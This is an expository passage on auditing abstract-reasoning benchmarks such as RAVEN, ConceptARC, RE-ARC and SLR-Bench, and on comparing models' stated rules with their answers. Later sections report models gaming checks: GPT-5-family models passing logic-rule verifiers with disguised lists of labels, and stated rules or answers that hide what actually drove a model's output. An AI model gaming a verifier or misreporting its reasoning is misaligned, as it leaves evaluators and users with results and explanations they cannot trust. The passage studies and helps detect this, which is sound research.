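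Choosing examples deliberately is usually more efficient than adding random ones. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks in which a known set of examples is enough to identify the rule. In the simplest kind, the solver must work out how one string of letters becomes another, and what happens to each letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it. The outputs for all strings of up to k letters then determine the rule, and this set of examples is called a characteristic sample. With the letters a and b and k = 2, it contains six strings (leaving out the empty one): a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb. If ba becomes bb and the others stay the same, the rule is that an a turns into b when it follows a b. Like the condition in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, this guarantee holds only within one family of rules. A rule that also changed the tenth letter of every string would fit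 the same six examples.

### RAVEN and its answer options

The answer options in a multiple-choice benchmark need an audit too. The classic failure is *RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019). It imitates Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which a person sees a three-by-three grid of figures with the last one missing, works out the rules that govern the rows, and picks the missing figure from eight options. A program generated 70,000 such puzzles and made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct answer, such as its shape, size or colour.

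Making each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct figure reveals the answer. Suppose the correct figure is a small dark triangle, and that three of the wrong options change its shape, two change its size and two change its colour. Five of the eight options are then triangles, six are small and six are dark. A solver that picks the most common value of each attribute finds the small dark triangle without looking at the grid.

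In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2021), Hu, Ma and colleagues demonstrated the flaw by training neural networks on the answer options alone. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time. A standard image-recognition network picked the right option more than 70% of the time, and a network designed for RAVEN did so more than 90% of the time, about the same as with the whole puzzle.

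The corrected version, I-RAVEN, keeps the puzzles but builds the answer options differently. The new procedure starts with the correct answer and adds a copy with one attribute changed, say a small dark square. It then copies both figures with a second attribute changed, which makes four, and copies all four with a third attribute changed, which makes eight. The options are now split evenly between triangles and squares, small and large, and dark and light, so no value is the most common. The accuracy of networks trained on the options alone fell to roughly chance.

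The flaw casts doubt on earlier results, because a program could score high on RAVEN by using the answer options instead of the rules. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) report in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* that they had earlier taken programs that exceeded human accuracy on RAVEN and tested them on variations of the same concepts. They found evidence that the programs had not learned those concepts in a general way.

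### Trivial baselines

A trivial baseline is a solver that can't be using the intended rule because it lacks the necessary information or ignores it. One example is a network that receives only the answer options. Others always give the same answer, or the most common answer in the data. In rule induction, a solver could be given the test input without the demonstrations. The simplest baseline for ARC-style tasks returns the input grid unchanged. Moskvichev and colleagues acknowledge that this would solve a small number of the tasks in ConceptARC, and that a few others are ambiguous. They argue that a shortcut is very unlikely to solve most of the tasks for any concept, because each concept has ten different tasks.

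A solver that always gives the same answer can score well above chance. The *PotARCin* benchmark (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), described in a later section, includes a test in which a model must judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows a rule, and passes only if all five judgements are right. Coin-toss guessing would pass about 3% of the time (1/32). But about 71% of the pairs are invalid, so a solver that always answers "invalid" should pass about 18% of the time (0.71⁵). The actual figure was 19.1% on ARC tasks and 16.0% on a new set of tasks. One of the models tested scored 14.0% on the new set, which is well above the coin-toss rate but below the score from always answering "invalid".

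A low score from a blind solver is reassuring only if the solver is good at finding shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model the options from popular benchmarks without the questions. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark with ten options per question, the model scored 23% when they only prompted it and 41% after they trained it on the options. They also tested GoldenSwag, a version of the HellaSwag benchmark that other researchers had cleaned up because models could answer so much of the original blind. Prompting alone gave lower blind accuracy on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained model scored higher, at 93% compared with 87%. TruthfulQA's questions were cut from four options to two after researchers found that the right answer was often the odd one out. The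 trained model still scored 83% on the two-option version, where guessing would score 50%.

Models can sometimes answer a question blind even when the question isn't flawed. *BenchMarker* (2026) flags possible shortcuts by having three strong models answer each question blind and taking a majority vote, because any one model's results are noisy. It also considers how the models succeeded. Models did much better on questions that they could also answer blind, but slightly worse, if anything, on those that it classified as having shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues note that a model with access to both the question and the options doesn't necessarily use an available shortcut.

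Subtracting the baseline from a model's score therefore doesn't measure its real ability. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a better method. The benchmark, which tests deduction rather than induction, gives the solver a paragraph of premises and a statement to label "true", "false" or "uncertain". Random guessing scores 33.3%, and always giving the majority answer, "uncertain", scores 35.0%. But the program that generated the benchmark introduced a shortcut. Every true or false statement was the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its words also appeared in the paragraph, whereas the uncertain statements came from elsewhere. A simple rule that checked for this overlap and looked for negating phrases scored 71.8%, higher than six of the ten models tested. Another rule scored 66.4% without using the paragraph.

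Chen and colleagues then re-scored the models on only the items that the overlap rule got wrong. GPT-5.5's score fell from 88.8% to 83.2%, so the shortcut can explain little of it. Subtracting the baseline would have left GPT-5.5 with only 17 points. DeepSeek R1's score fell much further, from 80.9% to 66.2%. The human participants' score rose from 73.0% to 77.8%, which suggests that the remaining items were not simply harder. However, there were only 18 participants, with seven questions each.

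Scores sometimes need to be compared with a baseline other than random guessing. Chen and colleagues swapped the paragraphs between items but still marked responses against the original answers, so a model that reasoned correctly would have answered "uncertain" every time and scored 35.0%. GPT-4o-mini did answer "uncertain" on every item, but this is weak evidence of reasoning because it already gave that answer too often on the ordinary test.

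### When a task generator changes the rule

Testing a rule on many inputs requires more than the few examples ARC provides, so researchers often write programs to generate more. A generator for an existing task is based on a guess about the intended rule. If the guess is too broad, the new examples may require knowledge that the demonstrations don't provide. If it is too narrow, a program that uses a shortcut may solve all the new examples.

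Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote a generator for each of the 400 tasks in ARC's public training set. The collection, RE-ARC, is deliberately broad. If all of a task's demonstrations share a grid size or number of objects that the transformation doesn't seem to require, the generator varies it. Each generator comes with a second program that computes the correct output for a given input, and Hodel keeps only the examples on which the two programs agree. This ensures that the examples follow Hodel's version of the rule, but not that a solver could infer that version. Hodel admits that the true rule of an ARC task "is not well-defined". He wanted most people who knew only the original examples to be able to solve any new one within three guesses, but he doesn't guarantee it.

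ARC task a85d4709 illustrates the problem. Every demonstration grid is three cells by three, and each row contains one grey cell, whose position (left, middle or right) determines the colour of the whole row in the output. RE-ARC also generates wider grids, where it divides each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the odd cell. In a row of nine cells, an odd cell in the second column falls in the left-hand region, so the row gets the "left" colour. But a solver could equally conclude from the demonstrations that the second column means the "middle" colour, or that only the exact centre does. Beger and colleagues point out that the RE-ARC rule is consistent with the demonstrations, but that a solver would have little reason to infer it.

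*ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) took the opposite approach, using generators that stay close to the original examples. For a85d4709, its generator keeps the three-by-three grid with one grey cell per row. To avoid making the generators too narrow, Moffitt required each one to be able to reproduce all of its task's original examples. In another task, for example, the solver must draw a green border around each of three pink boxes and fill any holes in them with yellow. It would have been easier to generate only boxes without holes, but then a program that ignored holes would have passed.

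The choice of generator can greatly change a result. Beger and colleagues had models write programs for the rules they inferred from ARC tasks, and accuracy dropped to roughly 3% when the programs were checked on RE-ARC's examples instead of ARC-GEN's. Anyone who had used only RE-ARC might have concluded that the models understood almost nothing. RE-ARC's breadth is useful for training a system that generalises widely, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a solver found the rule that the demonstrations support.

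Generated examples can also deter specification gaming. In 2025 Google ran a contest to write the shortest Python program for each of the 400 tasks. Moffitt expected that if programs were checked only on the original examples, many contestants would pass by storing the known output grids in their programs, for instance as compressed text. The organisers therefore ran each program on hundreds of ARC-GEN examples per task, about 100,000 in total. Contestants could still have stored all the answers, but their programs would have been far too long to win.

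### Reviewing the tasks by hand

Some flaws are easiest for a person to find. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that creates entirely new ARC-style tasks. They used it to produce ConceptARC-100, which has 1,600 tasks, 100 for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Each task combines a layout of objects, a way of selecting some of them and an action to perform on the selected ones. For example, the solver might have to recolour every object inside a rectangle.

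They had already built in automatic precautions. The three demonstrations of a task had to vary in relevant ways, such as the shape, orientation or number of objects, and for some tasks any arrangement in the test inputs also had to appear in the demonstrations. To find duplicate tasks, they ran each task's program on the inputs of tasks from other concepts. If two programs disagree on any input, their rules are different, but agreement on every input tested doesn't prove that the rules are the same. They found five pairs of apparent duplicates and replaced them. A task author could use the same comparison to check whether a suspected alternative rule differs from the intended one.

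A reviewer then checked whether every task applied its rule consistently and whether the three demonstrations determined the rule unambiguously. Despite the automatic precautions, the reviewer judged 6.2% of the tasks, or about 99, inconsistent or ambiguous. After Mondorf and colleagues corrected these, a second audit of the whole set found four more. Without the review, some failures caused by faulty tasks would have counted against the models.

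A reviewer will notice an ambiguity only if they think of the rival rule, though, and someone looking at coloured grids could miss a rule like the earlier "take the middle-sized number". A program search over the digits could easily find such a rule, but it might also produce many rivals that no solver would use. It therefore makes sense to search by program first, then have a person decide which of the rivals it finds are plausible enough to need another demonstration.

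## Reading the rules that models state

Auditing the tasks can reveal rules that a solver might use by mistake, but not which rule it used. One way to find that out is to ask the solver. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) had models state a rule with every answer, then read the rules to count how many were the intended ones. They posted the paper in October 2025 and later revised it as *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. Where the two versions differ, the figures below follow the revision.

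### How the study worked

The tasks came from ConceptARC, the benchmark that Moskvichev and colleagues built around 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "extend to boundary". Each concept has ten tasks with three test inputs each, for a total of 480 test items. The designers wrote the tasks by hand and meant them to be easy for people. Because each task depends on one simple concept, what a correct rule should mention is usually clearer than in the original ARC.

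Beger and colleagues presented each item in a fresh conversation, so a model could not carry anything over between items. The model received the demonstrations and the test input as matrices of digits in the text version and as coloured pictures in the image version. The researchers prompted it to give the transformation rule in words and the output grid in separate fields. A program compared the grid with the correct answer and accepted only an exact match.

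People judged the rules. One member of the team compared each rule with the one that ConceptARC's designers had in mind, and put it in one of three classes:

- **Correct-intended:** the rule captures the intended abstraction.
- **Correct-unintended:** the rule works on the demonstrations but misses the intended abstraction.
- **Incorrect:** the rule doesn't work on the demonstrations.

A second team member reviewed each label, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. They also tried language models as judges, but the models were not good enough.

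In one task, the solver must extract an object that lies on top of a background pattern. One person's rule was to take the shape imposed on the background and use it as the solution, which is correct-intended. o3's rule was to find the one colour absent from both the first row and the first column, then crop the grid to the smallest rectangle that contains it. The team labelled this rule correct-unintended because it fits all three demonstrations only because the object never touches the top row or the left column.

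The human rules came from unpublished data that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected for their own study. Their participants saw coloured grids, built the output in an editor and, if the output was right, described how they had solved the task.

### The rules behind correct grids

The main comparison used three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had a medium reasoning budget and could run Python code. The table gives the results for the text version. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

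| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

With one attempt each, o3 was slightly more accurate than people. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. More reasoning did not obviously lower o3's share, which stayed between 27% and 33% across the four combinations of low or medium effort, with or without Python, even though its accuracy ranged from 68% to 77%.

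When o3 got a grid wrong in the text version, 52.1% of its stated rules were unintended but still fitted every demonstration. Multiplying out the figures shows that o3 produced the correct grid for 96% of the items where it stated the intended rule, and for about 55% of the items where it stated an unintended one. ConceptARC's test inputs therefore expose shortcuts a little less than half the time.

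Over all 480 items, whether or not the output grid was correct, o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule about 57% of the time, and Gemini about 46%. Yet o3's accuracy was 20 points higher than Claude's, because Claude more often stated the intended rule and then failed to produce the correct grid. Formatting accounted for a small part of this, since Claude's accuracy rises from 55.0% to 59.2% if the scoring also accepts correct grids in other formats. These labels don't support concluding from the accuracy gap that o3 was much better than Claude at finding the rules.

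All three models are now well behind the frontier, and there seems to be no published study that has repeated the analysis of stated rules on newer ones. Mondorf and colleagues came closest. They ran recent open-weight models on the original ConceptARC and on their new tasks, measuring accuracy and studying how the models represent the tasks internally, but they did not analyse stated rules. The most accurate model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 86.7% of the original items right, more than o3, but only 63.5% on ConceptARC-100, even though Mondorf and colleagues judged the new tasks no harder. They suspect that some models were trained on the original tasks, which have been public since 2023. If so, a newer model's high score on ConceptARC is even weaker evidence about the rule the model used than o3's score was.

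### Six kinds of unintended rule

The paper's appendix sorts common unintended rules into six kinds. They overlap, and they don't cover every case.

The first kind treats the digits that stand for colours as numbers. In one "above and below" task, the solver should pick out the odd colour by its position. o3's rule instead started from the cells containing "the largest non-zero colour in the grid" and changed any cells of the other colour above them in the same column to that largest colour. In both demonstrations, the odd colour happened to have the higher number.

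A single column, simplified from the task, shows where the two rules give different outputs. In this example, the intended rule spreads the odd colour at the bottom through the coloured cells above it. If the column reads 0, 3, 3, 8 from top to bottom, where 0 is the black background, the intended rule gives 0, 8, 8, 8. o3's rule gives the same output, because 8 is larger than 3. If the bottom cell is 2 instead, a person would see the same puzzle in different colours, and the intended rule gives 0, 2, 2, 2. But o3's rule starts from the 3s and changes nothing, because there is no other colour above them.

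The second kind uses contact between neighbouring cells in place of a larger spatial idea. For an "inside and outside" task, Gemini proposed turning a magenta cell black if it touches a black area connected to the edge of the grid. Being reachable from the edge is a sensible test of being outside, but the rule applies it to each cell separately. If the task is to delete magenta shapes that lie outside a container, the rule would remove the outer cells of a solid three-by-three block but leave its centre, which touches no black cell. Similarly, in a "clean up" task, o3 recoloured each cell to match the majority of its four neighbours instead of separating the objects from the noise around them.

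Rules of the third kind are long procedures that give the right result without mentioning the concept. For an "extract objects" task, o3 wrote a five-step algorithm that removes the background from each row, finds the shortest stretch that repeats along the rows, and then does the same down the columns. The algorithm correctly isolates one copy of a repeating pattern in every demonstration. Beger and colleagues suggest that models resort to such rules after simpler ones have failed.

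The fourth kind is a proxy, a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. In one task, the solver must identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude picked the colour with the lowest density, which it defined as the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that encloses them. This often works because covering part of a shape hides some of its cells but usually leaves the enclosing rectangle the same size.

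For example, if a three-by-three square lies on the centre of a five-by-five square, the lower square has 25 − 9 = 16 visible cells in a rectangle of 25, a density of 0.64. The upper square has a density of 9/9 = 1, and the rule correctly picks the lower one. If the upper shape is instead a plus sign made of five cells, it fills 5 of the 9 cells in its rectangle, a density of 0.56, while the square beneath it has 20 of 25 cells visible, a density of 0.80. The rule then wrongly picks the upper shape. Claude's rule would still have given the correct answer on all three of the task's test inputs, so scoring the grids could not have exposed the flaw.

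In the fifth kind, the model describes each demonstration separately instead of finding what they have in common. One "complete shape" task provides a grey template for the finished shape, but o3 ignored it and linked the finished shape to the number of coloured cells in each demonstration. Its rule also removed the most frequent colour, which happened to be grey in every demonstration.

The sixth kind relies on there being few plausible answers. In one "horizontal and vertical" task, the output always seems to have a cyan line either along the top or down the right-hand side. The correct choice depends on the orientation of the coloured shapes, but o3 based its choice on whether the grid already contained a cyan cell. A rule like this will be right about half the time, even if it is unrelated to the task.

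Unintended rules were most common for the concept "top and bottom 3D", which includes the stacking task. In the text version, they made up 71% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations, compared with an average of 30% across concepts. Few of the models' rules for this concept mentioned depth.

These examples also show that the label "correct-unintended" covers two faults. The density rule and the largest-digit rule will fail if the inputs change slightly, so they are shortcuts in the strict sense. The five-step algorithm may generalise quite well, and its main fault is that no person would think of the task that way. The first fault matters much more when judging whether a model's rule will hold up on new cases, but both matter if the model is meant to explain its reasoning to people.

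### Images and the opposite error

Accuracy fell sharply with images. Without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right, Claude 5.2% and Gemini 4.2%. With Python, which let the models use image-processing libraries, o3 reached 29.2%, while the other two barely improved.

But the models could often state the intended rule for an item whose grid they got wrong. The next table compares how often they produced the correct grid with how often they stated the intended rule, over all 480 items with Python available. The text figures for rules come from the calculation above.

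| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

In the image version, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, by margins too large to be chance. Accuracy therefore overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rule from text, and understated how often all three models found it from images. For example, in a task that requires removing the highest and lowest shapes, o3 described the rule correctly from the images but produced the wrong grid.

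Most of the trouble probably came from misreading the grids. Models often misjudged a grid's dimensions, misplaced objects slightly or matched a colour to the wrong digit. The team found that such errors contributed to the result on 49% of o3's items, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Python helped o3 much more with the grids than with the rules. By the same calculation as before, o3 at medium effort without Python stated the intended rule for about 30% of items, although its accuracy was only 5.6%. Adding Python raised its accuracy by about 24 points and the share of items with the intended rule by about 10 points.

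Even so, the models found the intended rule far less often from images than from text. When only the rule is scored, o3 falls from 57% with text to 40% with images, and Claude falls from 57% to 14%. A later section discusses a score that requires both the rule and the grid.

### How far to trust the labels

Since the results depend on people's judgement, Beger and colleagues tested whether different people would judge alike. Four annotators independently labelled 192 rules, one each from o3, Claude, Gemini and a person for 48 test items. On average, two annotators agreed on 84.8% of the rules. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so the team also calculated Cohen's kappa,

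κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 if the annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Here it was 0.70, conventionally described as substantial, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the rules.

Disagreement on 15% of rules matters when the gap between o3 and people is 20 points. Random errors are unlikely to have created that gap, because they would affect the labels for both, and a second reader also reviewed the final labels. Consistent bias is a bigger worry, because annotators could often have guessed from the wording whether a person or a model had written a rule. A rule about "cells" and "bounding boxes" may look unintended even when it is equivalent to a rule about objects.

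The models were less consistent than the annotators. The team ran each model three times on 48 items in the text version, without Python. Overall rates barely changed between runs, but a model's rules received the same label in all three runs on only about 55% of items. Any two runs agreed on 66% to 71% of labels, well below the 84.8% for two annotators reading the same rule, so differences in judgement can't explain all of the variation. o3's grids were more stable than its rules. On 81% of items, its grid was either right in all three runs or wrong in all three, so it must sometimes have reached the same result with a different class of rule. The labels are therefore good evidence of how often a model states unintended rules, but a single label is weak evidence of how that model will treat the same task next time.

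The human figures are the weakest part of the comparison. Nobody collected rules from people who got the grid wrong, and the team could not classify 18.8% of the rules behind people's correct grids, mostly because they were missing or unclear. If those rules resembled the rest, the share that was unintended or incorrect would be about 9% instead of 7%. If none of them was the intended rule, the share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, since a person who writes something vague after solving a puzzle has usually still understood it, but the size of the gap is uncertain. There is stronger evidence that people could find the intended rules, since at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 items.

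A different method can partly fill in the missing rules. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, worked backwards from people's wrong answers to ARC-AGI-1 tasks. They started with a program for the intended rule, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong grid that the person had drawn. This explained about half of the wrong attempts they examined. Of those, only 1.7% matched a program that fitted all the demonstrations, and 21% matched one that fitted some of them. People who answered incorrectly had usually chosen a rule that the demonstrations contradicted.

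LeGris and colleagues found such fully fitting rival rules behind 6.7% of the explained errors of Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested. In the ConceptARC study, a far higher share of o3's wrong grids, 52.1%, came with an unintended rule. The models and tasks differed, but the method probably matters too. A program a few edits away from the intended one is unlikely to sort colours by their digits or measure density, so the search would miss many of the rules in the appendix. Reading a model's stated rules can reveal ones that nobody would have thought to search for.

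### Whether a stated rule is the rule used

A model could produce its grid without using the rule it states and then write a plausible rule to match, which would make the stated rules much less useful as evidence. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. As a partial check, they judged whether each stated rule accurately described the model's grid. It did in over 90% of cases for every model, in both versions, and in 98.1% of cases for o3 with text.

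When the grid is correct, a matching stated rule is weak evidence that the solver used that rule, because several rules can produce the same grid. In the earlier row task, for example, a solver could choose the middle-sized number but state the rule about the middle cell.

Wrong grids provide a better test. o3 got 117 grids wrong in the text version, and for 61 of them it stated a rule that fitted all the demonstrations but was not the intended one. Only about nine of o3's rules across the text version failed to match their grids. Even if all nine were among these 61, around 50 of the wrong grids would still match the rule o3 stated. A rule that played no part in producing a wrong grid would be unlikely to fit every demonstration and also predict that grid. It is simpler to suppose that o3 usually followed something close to the rule it stated than that it worked out the grid first and then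 searched for a rule that fitted everything.

*PotARCin*, by Beger and colleagues, gives more reason for doubt. It had five frontier models from 2026 write their rule for an ARC task as a program, and separately asked them to do other things with the rule, such as judging whether a new pair of grids followed it. When a model had written a program that passed the task's own examples but then made a mistake elsewhere, the mistake agreed with the program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is expected, since a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. But the result shows that most of the mistakes did not come from faithfully applying a slightly faulty rule, and that the models could write a good rule in one conversation and contradict it in another.

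The link between stating a rule and acting on it also seems weaker in models than in people. In the text game *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng and colleagues measured the correlation between how well players could state the rules and how efficiently they succeeded. It was 0.85 for people and 0.54 for models. Some models may have done well by recalling similar past episodes without inducing a rule.

Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When to Call an Apple Red*, tested the link directly, although not on rule induction. They coloured a controlled share of the pixels in line drawings, producing, for example, an apple that was 20% red and otherwise white. Each model stated the minimum share that would justify calling the object red, and also named the object's colour. GPT-5-mini broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases when the object had a strongly associated colour. In one reply it set the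 threshold at 50%, noted that the apple was mostly white, and still answered "red". It could estimate the coloured share accurately, so errors in reading the picture do not alone explain the result.

People in the same experiment did not follow their stated rules exactly either. Those who stated a threshold before seeing the drawings chose 60% on average, but switched colours at about 33%. Nemitz and colleagues argue that people were trying to follow their rule but overestimated how much colour they saw. Earlier studies found a bias of this kind, but only of 10% to 20%, which probably doesn't explain the whole gap. People differed more clearly from the models in applying much the same threshold to every kind of drawing, whereas the models followed their rules less often for familiar objects than for abstract shapes.

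A stated rule may also omit what actually determined the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that 12 open-weight reasoning models, given prompts that contained hints, acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of cases in their private reasoning but in only 28.6% in the text of the answer. The rules in the ConceptARC study were part of the answer. If a model solved a task by noticing that one colour had a higher number but stated its rule in terms of position, the annotators would have classed the rule as intended. The true share of shortcuts could therefore be higher than the labelled share, and a model's reasoning, where available, is worth reading alongside its rule.

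*MIRAGE* (2024) showed language models facts that followed a rule in one setting, then tested them on the same rule in that setting or a different one. The models did best when the setting stayed the same, and the paper concluded that they did not rely on abstract rules when reasoning inductively. The result does not support so strong a conclusion, since a model might have a general rule and still apply it less reliably in an unfamiliar form. The paper also predates the reasoning models discussed here, which usually produce grids that fit the rules they state.

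### Would people do the same with digits?

One objection is that the comparison with people was unfair, because the people saw coloured squares while the models read digits. A person given only a matrix of numbers might also notice that the odd colour is always the largest number, and write about rows and values instead of shapes.

Beger and colleagues reply that nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts under the same conditions, but that their argument doesn't depend on it. Other researchers had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and the stated rules show that a correct grid is not enough to establish that.

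The reply successfully defends that claim, but it doesn't justify the stronger claim that models are inherently more prone to shortcuts than people, because the study changed the solver and the format at the same time. The same problem affects the paper's comparison of vocabulary. In rules for correct grids, people more often used words such as "object", "shape" and "line", while models given text more often used words such as "cell", "row" and "value". The team chose the two lists of words by hand after looking at the rules, and any solver given a matrix of digits is very likely to use words from the second list.

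The image results suggest that the digits aren't the only cause. When o3 worked from coloured pictures, 30% of its correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule, slightly more than the 27% with text. This isn't conclusive either, because o3 could use Python to turn the pictures back into numbers and still had to write its answer in digits. In a small follow-up described in a later section, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with arbitrary symbols, which removes the numerical order for the model. The reverse experiment, in which people would see the digits and state their rules, is missing.

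## Checking a written rule on a renamed copy of the task

In the ConceptARC study, people assigned the labels by judging what a model's sentence meant and whether it matched the designers' idea. If a model writes its rule as a program instead, a computer can run that rule on altered versions of the task. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff and colleagues automatically detected one kind of shortcut by renaming the objects in each task and checking whether the model's rule still worked.

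### Inductive logic programming and SLR-Bench

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers logical rules from labelled examples. An ILP task consists of background knowledge B, which is a list of facts, together with positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. The solver must find a hypothesis H, made up of one or more rules, such that

B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and

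B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻,

where ⊨ means "logically implies". In other words, the facts and the hypothesis together must imply all the positive examples (completeness) and none of the negative ones (consistency).

The eastbound-or-westbound train tasks fit this format. The facts describe each train's cars, the eastbound trains are the positive examples and the westbound trains are the negative ones. The solver writes its hypothesis in Prolog, a logic programming language. The rule about red cars looks like this:

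`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

The symbol `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and capital letters stand for variables, so the rule reads "train T is eastbound if T has a car C and C is red". Prolog treats anything it can't derive as false, so the rule doesn't need to mention westbound trains.

The tasks come from SLR-Bench, which Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. A generator picks a hidden rule, then creates random trains and labels them with the rule until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. The benchmark has 20 difficulty levels with 50 test tasks each. Tasks range from two trains and a rule with one condition at level 1 to 32 trains and a rule with five conditions at level 20. In levels 1 to 5, the trains come in pairs that differ only in the facts relevant to the rule. From level 6, the trains are random and a language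 model writes 30% of the rules. Its rules can be more elaborate, such as "the train has more green cars than yellow cars".

The prompt asks for the shortest rule that works, in the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body`, using only the listed kinds of fact. Helff, Omar and colleagues score more leniently, counting any hypothesis as correct if it is complete and consistent on the listed trains, because the same rule can be written in many ways. This is sensible, since otherwise a solver would lose marks for putting two conditions in a different order. But the check is extensional, so a list of labels can satisfy it.

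### How the renaming test works

Helff and colleagues call their method Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT). Let the original task be T = (B, E⁺, E⁻), and let Φ be a one-to-one renaming of its objects, the trains and cars. Attributes such as "red" and "short" keep their names. Applying Φ throughout T gives a copy, T^Φ = (B^Φ, E⁺^Φ, E⁻^Φ), with the same logical structure. The model answers T once, and a program checks that answer on both versions. A hypothesis is a shortcut with respect to T and Φ if it is complete and consistent on T but not on T^Φ.

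In their two-train example, train0 has a red car, car0, and goes east, while train1 has a blue car, car1, and goes west. In the renamed copy, train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, car0 becomes c1 and car1 becomes c2, while the colors and directions stay the same. The table shows how three hypotheses do.

| Hypothesis | Original task | Renamed task |
|---|---|---|
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).` | Passes: implies train0 is eastbound, but not train1 | Passes: implies t1 is eastbound, but not t2 |
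| `eastbound(train0).` | Passes: states that train0 is eastbound | Fails: implies nothing about t1 |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, car0).` | Passes: only train0 has car0 | Fails: no train has car0 |

The second hypothesis is a plain list of labels, with only one entry here. The third is the same list disguised as a rule. It has a variable, an "if" and a condition, but the condition only identifies train0 by the name of its car. With more trains, a disguised list joins several such conditions with "or".

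A rule that contains no object names will pass the second check if it passed the first. Replacing the old names with the new ones in every line turns any derivation of "train0 is eastbound" from the original facts into a derivation of "t1 is eastbound" from the renamed facts, and reversing the replacement turns any derivation from the renamed facts into one from the originals. The wording of a general rule therefore never causes IPT to flag it as a shortcut.

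The new names should not appear in the original task. If Φ only shuffled the existing names, a rule that just lists the eastbound trains by name could still pass by luck. With two trains, one of them eastbound, a random shuffle leaves the name train0 on the eastbound train half the time. With ten trains, five of them eastbound, there are 252 ways to choose the five eastbound names, so such a list passes one shuffle in 252 on average. The group's released tool avoids this by using new names, such as iso_t0 for train0.

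For Prolog rules, a program could also reject any answer that contains an object's name. This would catch both kinds of list, but also a correct rule with a harmless extra line about train0. IPT rejects an answer only if its success depends on the names. However, it rejects a nearly correct rule with one train added by name as an exception, just as it rejects a complete list, although the rule involves much more induction.

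### Which models listed the labels

Helff and colleagues tested 16 models or settings on the 1,000 test tasks, with one answer per task. Of the 16,000 answers, 500 (3.1%) passed only the extensional check. All 500 came from OpenAI's GPT-5 family of reasoning models and one of the three models tested in the openly documented Olmo 3 family. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Mistral's Ministral models produced none.

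The models produced both kinds of list. On one task, GPT-5 mini just named ten eastbound trains. On another, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other cars it named.

The next table gives results for selected models. The last column divides the number of shortcuts by the number of tasks where the model found no rule that passed both checks, because it might have given a list instead on those tasks.

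| Model | Passed extensional check | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Shortcuts as share of tasks not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 81.8% | 0.4% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 87.8% | 79.5% | 8.3% | 40% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 71.0% | 67.8% | 3.2% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 54.8% | 54.8% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 83.8% | 47.0% | 36.8% | 69% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 39.8% | 38.5% | 1.3% | 2% |
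| Olmo 3 32B | 45.0% | 45.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 41.2% | 41.2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.2% | 32.2% | 0% | 0% |

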